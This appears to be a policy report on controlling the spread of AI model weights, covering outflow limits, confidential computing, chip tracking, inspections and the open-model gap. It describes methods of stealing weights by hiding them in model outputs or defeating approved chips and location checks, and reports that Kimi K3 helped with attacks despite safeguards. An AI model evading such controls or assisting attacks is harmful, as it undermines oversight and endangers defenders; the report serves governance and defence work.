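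A strict limit also restricts legitimate users. One megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, assuming four bytes per token, which is enough to send 50 tokens a second to some 600 people at once. A company with millions of customers would need far more. It could save capacity by compressing answers or removing the model's written reasoning. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the restricted area, and that the weaker model write the full text.

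Outflow limits protect large models much better than small ones. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. At one megabit a second, a four-gigabyte model could be copied out in about nine hours. Under their draft, large transfers between enclaves go on encrypted disks, so inspectors would have to track the disks as well as the network.

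Someone might steal a model's weights by hiding pieces of them in its ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model should have produced those answers. The check would either catch the thief or force them to send the weights more slowly. A stricter check leaves less room for hidden data but wrongly flags more answers, since the same model can give slightly different results on different machines.

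Limiting a connection's speed requires no new science, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early controls of this kind. Limits that a rival government could trust are much less developed, because that government would need to know that the device enforcing the limit is genuine and that the site has no other connection.

### Files that only certain chips can open

A thief who copies encrypted weights gets only scrambled data, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which exposes them. Some recent chips reduce this exposure with confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a report of its identity and software. Whoever controls the weights checks this report and releases the decryption key only to an approved chip, which decrypts the weights internally.

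This would make a stolen copy useless on other machines, but only if no unencrypted copy exists. The chips' reports cannot show whether somebody made one during training. An attacker who breaks into one approved chip and extracts the unencrypted weights can run them anywhere. Approving more chips therefore adds places where the weights could leak, much as adding holders does in the earlier formula.

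In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests on a model without exposing either side's secrets. But Baker and colleagues, who describe the pilot, expect that attackers could defeat current versions of the technology. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and vendors do not claim that their commercial designs resist physical attack. That is a serious gap if the suspected cheat is the government of the country where the chips are located.

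Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing secure processors and tamper-proof cases and adding them to existing chips would take one to three years. Designing more secure chips and replacing most of the current stock could take two to five years. Models that work only on particular hardware, even without encryption, are further from use.

Whoever controls the keys could also turn off a model that another country depends on. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect users from one government's sudden decision, but if approval had to be unanimous, a single ally of the offender could block action.

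### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues argue that chips are easier to account for than data or algorithms because they are specialised and take up much more space. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers inspections usable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

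Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre should contain 10,000 chips and its owner has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99^300,

or about 95%. The calculation works because the inspectors know how many chips there should be. A list of declared copies of a file gives them no such total.

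Inspectors must also be able to tell real chips from fakes. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had smuggled equipment to China and replaced it with non-working replicas carrying copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. They recommend that companies name their representatives in advance, and that inspectors check the representatives' credentials on arrival and confirm that the equipment works. Another option is to order owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

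Chips can also help prove their location remotely. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because congestion or an indirect route can delay it. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that a capable adversary could distort the measurements, and that the method cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse.

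Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The Chip Security Act, which was still a bill before the US Congress in early December (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*), would make chipmakers track exported AI chips and report suspected diversion. In March, the American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements unproven, but one of its sponsors says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. The law would reveal where a diverted chip was but would not disable it (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026).

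Knowing where a chip is isn't enough to tell whose weights it is running. Baker and colleagues propose recording the data that pass between chips, measuring the chips' power use and repeating a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the declared work accounts for almost all of the chips' time, little time is left for a secret model. Baker and colleagues think states could get around these technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

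Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews are closer to being ready for use, and unlike chip counts they might reveal an undeclared copy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator's scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Such a scheme would probably work better for secret data centres than for secret files, because a data centre needs many workers, while perhaps only two people know about a copied disk.

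### Smaller models and smaller buildings

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellite images can usually reveal an undisguised data centre with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In the study the paper relies on, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of cooling as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than published research suggests, but governments may also be able to hide large ones.

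Suspecting a site of a violation is of little use unless inspectors can enter it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

Satellites are more useful for checking limits on training than for finding people who run a stolen model. Scher considers clusters of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable. One server with eight newer chips, enough to hold Kimi K3, would be only slightly easier to find.

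Training is also becoming easier to hide. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today will take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The hardware could then fit in little more than a shipping container, rather than a site visible from space. Developers may also be able to combine many small data centres for one training run, so inspectors cannot safely ignore a site because it is too small to train the model alone.

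Lowering the size threshold for inspection would subject many more innocent sites to it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. For a model that runs on a laptop, inspectors would have to monitor consumer devices, and Barnett and colleagues rate such monitoring as low in readiness.

None of these methods can recover weights that a developer has already published. The file is outside any guarded site and needs no decryption key. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds no obvious parallel to this in nuclear proliferation, because a person with moderate skill can use published weights without the computing power needed to train them. Inspectors might notice a company running a published model on thousands of monitored chips, but they would miss a copy on a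 private server or in storage.

### What an inspector might take home

A foreign inspector with access to weights could leak them, and even one who sees only the building may learn how to break into it. Thiergart and colleagues would require anyone entering the areas holding protected weights unescorted to pass the strictest of five levels of vetting, which an official from a rival government would presumably fail. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because this would make inspection much harder. But a government worried about espionage might choose such a place because outsiders cannot easily enter.

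Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see sensitive code might have to live at the site and limit contact with their home country for a while. Some of what they learned could be out of date by the time they left, though a dangerous model might remain useful for much longer.

Governments could also restrict what an inspection reveals. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which both sides would examine a test program in advance and run it on a protected machine that would report only whether the model complied. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most a thousand bits, compared with 16 trillion in a two-terabyte file. Longer reports would help inspectors resolve doubtful cases, but even a few kilobytes might expose a valuable training method.

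Both sides would still have to trust the hardware doing the reporting. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether its location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. American inspectors would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip that reported on itself. Scher and Thiergart think building a data centre both countries trust could take years of joint work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking without relying on processors both sides trust, but so far it is only a schematic design.

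Counting chips exposes much less, because an inspector can read serial numbers without seeing any weights. Governments may therefore accept chip inspections first, even though they would learn little from them about who has copies of the weights.

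## What imperfect enforcement achieves

The locks, inspections and export rules described so far cannot guarantee that a dangerous model never spreads, but they may delay its spread. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts, whom it holds back and how much it burdens everyone else. A six-month delay helps a hospital by giving it time to repair its software, even if criminals obtain the model a month later. But if criminals already have a similar model and only the hospital has to wait for access, the delay leaves the hospital worse off.

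### Falling costs and growing demand

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND framework, Sytsma (2026) assumes that a group will acquire a dangerous capability if it is worth more to the group than it costs. Once one developer has shown that a capability is possible, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as chips improve, training methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More groups then want it, including more that a government would refuse, so keeping them out takes more work even if the rules stay the same.

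Suppose ten untrusted groups would each pay at least $100 million for a capability, 100 would pay at least $10 million, and 1,000 would pay at least $1 million. The cost starts at $100 million and falls to a third each year, the rate assumed earlier for training. The number of groups that find the capability worth buying then triples every year:

N = 10 × 3^t after t years.

If watching each group costs $1 million a year and the enforcers have $300 million a year, they run out of money when the number of groups reaches 300, after about 3.1 years.

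A rule that doubles the cost of acquiring the capability, such as an export control on chips, would give enforcers about seven and a half more months, because the cost halves in that time. Cheaper enforcement can help more. If watching a hundred times as many groups cost only ten times as much, perhaps because enforcers could check a few chip suppliers instead of every buyer, the same budget would last about 6.2 years.

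In Sytsma's framework, raising the cost of acquisition keeps a regime effective for a limited period, and enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly can extend that period. Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. A government may therefore be able to keep a regime working without reversing all three.

Raising the cost of a capability mainly deters groups that value it at only slightly more than it already costs. If a control raises the cost from $50 million to $100 million, a gang that would have paid $60 million gives up, but a state that would pay $1 billion does not. Sytsma expects that, in the long run, governments will have to control the means of using models to cause harm more than the models themselves.

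### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a developer that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised gangs, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or downloading a foreign one. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, often have fewer ways to get a substitute. Opportunists misuse a model only if it is easy to obtain.

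The developer can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders an early copy and publish later, publish at once with safeguards, or publish with few restrictions. Commey assumes that as long as the model stays restricted, adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute, independent of the other group. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it has one after t years is

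1 − e^(−λt).

Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when they obtain the model at a higher rate than defenders do. Publication gives everyone the model immediately, so it helps each group only to the extent that the group would otherwise still be waiting for access. The table applies Commey's illustrative rates over one year.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of having a substitute without publication | Percentage points added by publication |
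|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Close to 100 |

Suppose that access for all defenders would prevent $1 billion of harm, and access for all sophisticated adversaries would cause $1 billion. On average, publication would then prevent $497 million of harm through defenders and cause $387 million through sophisticated adversaries. Other considerations aside, publication is worthwhile only if opportunists would cause less than about $110 million of harm.

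Some other values reverse the result even without opportunists. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 82 percentage points for adversaries and only 22 for defenders. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. At the rates in the table, adversaries gain more capability from publication than defenders do if the model is more than 28% more useful to them than to defenders.

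The full version of Commey's model includes the general benefits of open access, the nuisance that safeguards cause honest users, and a penalty for copies that nobody can recall. With the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model for 1.72 years and then publish it. Publishing at once with safeguards is almost as good, permanent control is clearly worse, and publishing with few restrictions is worst. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit set in the analysis.

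Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, permanent control was best almost as often as publication with safeguards.

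These percentages depend on the values Commey chose to try, so they are not the probability that each policy is right. The time each group needs to find a substitute is one of six quantities that Commey lists as still unmeasured.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently is also doubtful. When another developer publishes a comparable model, both groups can download it on the same day. Attackers then gain an advantage only through other routes, such as theft, or by being better able to run the published model.

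If a spy agency already has an equivalent model, withholding another one does not slow the agency down. The case for control must then rest on keeping the model away from opportunists and on the danger of rare but very large losses.

### How far open models are behind

A developer that withholds its model can delay others only until somebody publishes a comparable one. The table gives recent estimates of that delay from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*; the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which reports figures from Mozilla; and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

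| What they compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of task that open and closed models can complete | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Hacking ability of open and closed models, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking ability of open and closed models, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
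| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open and closed models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | About 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |

The gap between open and closed models depends partly on the task. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI tested Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on 70 separate hacking tasks, and it matched a closed model released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require planning many steps, it only matched one released about seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. On some tasks there may be no gap. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, beat OpenAI's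 GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

When the leading models improve quickly, a model that scores far below them can also be only a few months behind. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American test described earlier, Kimi K3 fell well short of the latest leading models but did better than GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

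The 80,000 Hours figure compares countries, so it measures something slightly different from the others. Mozilla supports open models, and its technology chief has called its report partly advocacy, but the report's estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

These comparisons mostly use the best open models, which run on large clusters. In Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Tom's Hardware notes that these gaps are larger than the four months suggest. A criminal with one server is therefore further behind than a state agency with a data centre.

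Defenders' head start is limited by the gap before a comparable open model appears. Suppose the developer gives its model to defenders first, and each needs 4.8 months on average to finish repairs, which is Commey's baseline. If the chance of finishing stays constant over time, each defender has a 57% chance of finishing within a four-month gap and a 77% chance within a seven-month gap. If repairs take a year on average, these probabilities fall to 28% and 44%. Theft of the model would reduce them further.

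Keeping the model secret before its release can add to this time, because the estimates count from the closed model's release. Governments may also be able to widen the gap with chip controls. 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American chips. If so, these controls would delay many rival models at once, which better protection of one developer's weights would not do.

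The gap on hacking was larger through most of 2025, when AISI measured it at six to ten months. On general ability, an earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months, slightly less than the latest one. These changes don't show a steady trend, and a government that plans its defences around a fixed delay could have less time than it expects.

### Where users go instead

When a government blocks one model, its users may move to another. Lawfare describes three announcements as responses to the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June. A day after the withdrawal, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana also advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls." The order may have changed when or how the developers announced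 their models, but they could hardly have trained them in a day or two.

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models, also suggest some movement toward Chinese models. According to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, OpenRouter's customers used models from leading American and Chinese developers about equally in May, measured in tokens. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, which would give the Chinese models about 64% of the combined total. Mint attributes this partly to unpredictable access to American models, but low prices also attracted customers. Use of the American models rose too, so much of the Chinese models' growth must have come from new work.

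In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight models built in China, according to the Mozilla figures. But OpenRouter is only part of the market, and heavily used models don't necessarily earn much. Closed models took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. In a Mozilla survey reported by Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, 73% of large companies had adopted closed models and 57% used open ones.

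It matters for safety if people move from monitored services to models that nobody monitors. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines when making access harder steers people towards monitored services, when it has little effect, and when it backfires.

Suppose a company can do a job with a monitored model for $10 or an unmonitored one for $12. If identity checks added $3 to the cost of the monitored model, the company would switch to the unmonitored one. It would keep using the monitored model if the $3 were instead added to the cost of the unmonitored one, perhaps through a rule on renting chips. Restrictions are therefore less likely to backfire if honest users still have a convenient and affordable monitored option.

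Gomes makes a similar argument for combining restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. People who want to avoid oversight would still leave, but more of the others would stay. Gomes prefers to keep weights open and build monitoring into the chips, which requires technology that is not yet ready.

Gomes cites a Gartner survey as evidence that people get around restrictions. In the survey, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This suggests that bans are hard to enforce, but non-proliferation controls are not meant to stop employees who use a forbidden chatbot to write a report.

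Restrictions can also reduce competition. Mozilla estimates that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. It attributes much of the fall to open models, such as Llama 3.1 and those from DeepSeek, which pressured other companies to cut prices. Better chips and software must also have helped, so it is unclear how much prices would rise without open models.

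Lower prices also help attackers. According to AISI estimates that Commey cites, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable in the test, but an attacker could afford to try it many times.

Poorer countries could lose the most from a broad restriction on open models. Gomes points out that most countries cannot train advanced models, but many can download a small open model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages and laws. Without open models, they would depend more on foreign companies, which could raise prices or withdraw access. The United States and China together host 49 of the 101 public cloud regions that offer graphics chips.

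Restricting only the largest and most dangerous models would harm these countries less at first, because few of them have the chips to run such models widely. The harm could grow later, since developers often use large models to train better small ones. Researchers also could not examine the restricted models independently unless the developer or a government gave them supervised access.

### Using the time for defence

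Some critics argue that governments should put more effort into defending against misuse than into deciding who may have a model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that restrictions concentrate control over AI in a few companies while leaving defences against cyberattacks underfunded. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises the concern that attention to the most advanced models will distract from basic measures such as secure logins, phishing protection and checks on software suppliers.

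Such defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses or how they obtained it, and they don't require other governments to enforce anything. But repairs take time, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), the security researcher Sella Nevo expects AI to favour cyberattackers in the near term because defenders will need time to catch up.

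Suppose criminals with a certain model would do $100 million of damage a month until defenders finished repairing their systems, and the repairs take a year. If the criminals get the model when the repairs start, they do $1.2 billion of damage. If a control keeps it from them for the first six months of repairs, they do $600 million. The control is worthwhile if its cost, including losses to honest users, is less than the $600 million it saves. But if nobody starts the repairs until the criminals have the model, the control only postpones the damage.

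The critics are therefore right that restrictions are a poor substitute for defence, but one reason to have restrictions is to give defenders time to prepare. Defenders may need the restricted model itself to find flaws in their systems. A hosted version may not be enough, because its safeguards can obstruct defensive work, as closed models' safeguards did during Hugging Face's July investigation. A control that delays defenders' access for as long as attackers' wastes much of the time defenders could have used to prepare.

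Preparing for biological attacks takes longer than repairing most software. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against biological weapons made with the help of AI. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, one expands checks on people who buy biological materials, three aim to deter attackers through early warning, tracing and a rapid response to outbreaks, and two detect misuse through monitoring and shared warnings. RAND expects restrictions on materials and information to work best against individuals with little money or expertise. State programmes and well-funded groups can get around many of these restrictions, so it may be easier to deter them by raising their chance of being caught.

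Some of these measures will take years to build, but one developer can count on gaining only four to seven months by withholding its weights. Governments therefore have to start before such a model exists, or gain more time by controlling chips or reaching an agreement among all the countries whose developers could publish one.

Guarding materials also requires international cooperation. RAND finds that several of its measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. For instance, if American companies check every order for dangerous DNA, a buyer may turn to a foreign supplier that does not. That supplier's country would also be a haven, but other governments could isolate it more easily than a haven for model weights, because the supplier has to ship every order across a border.
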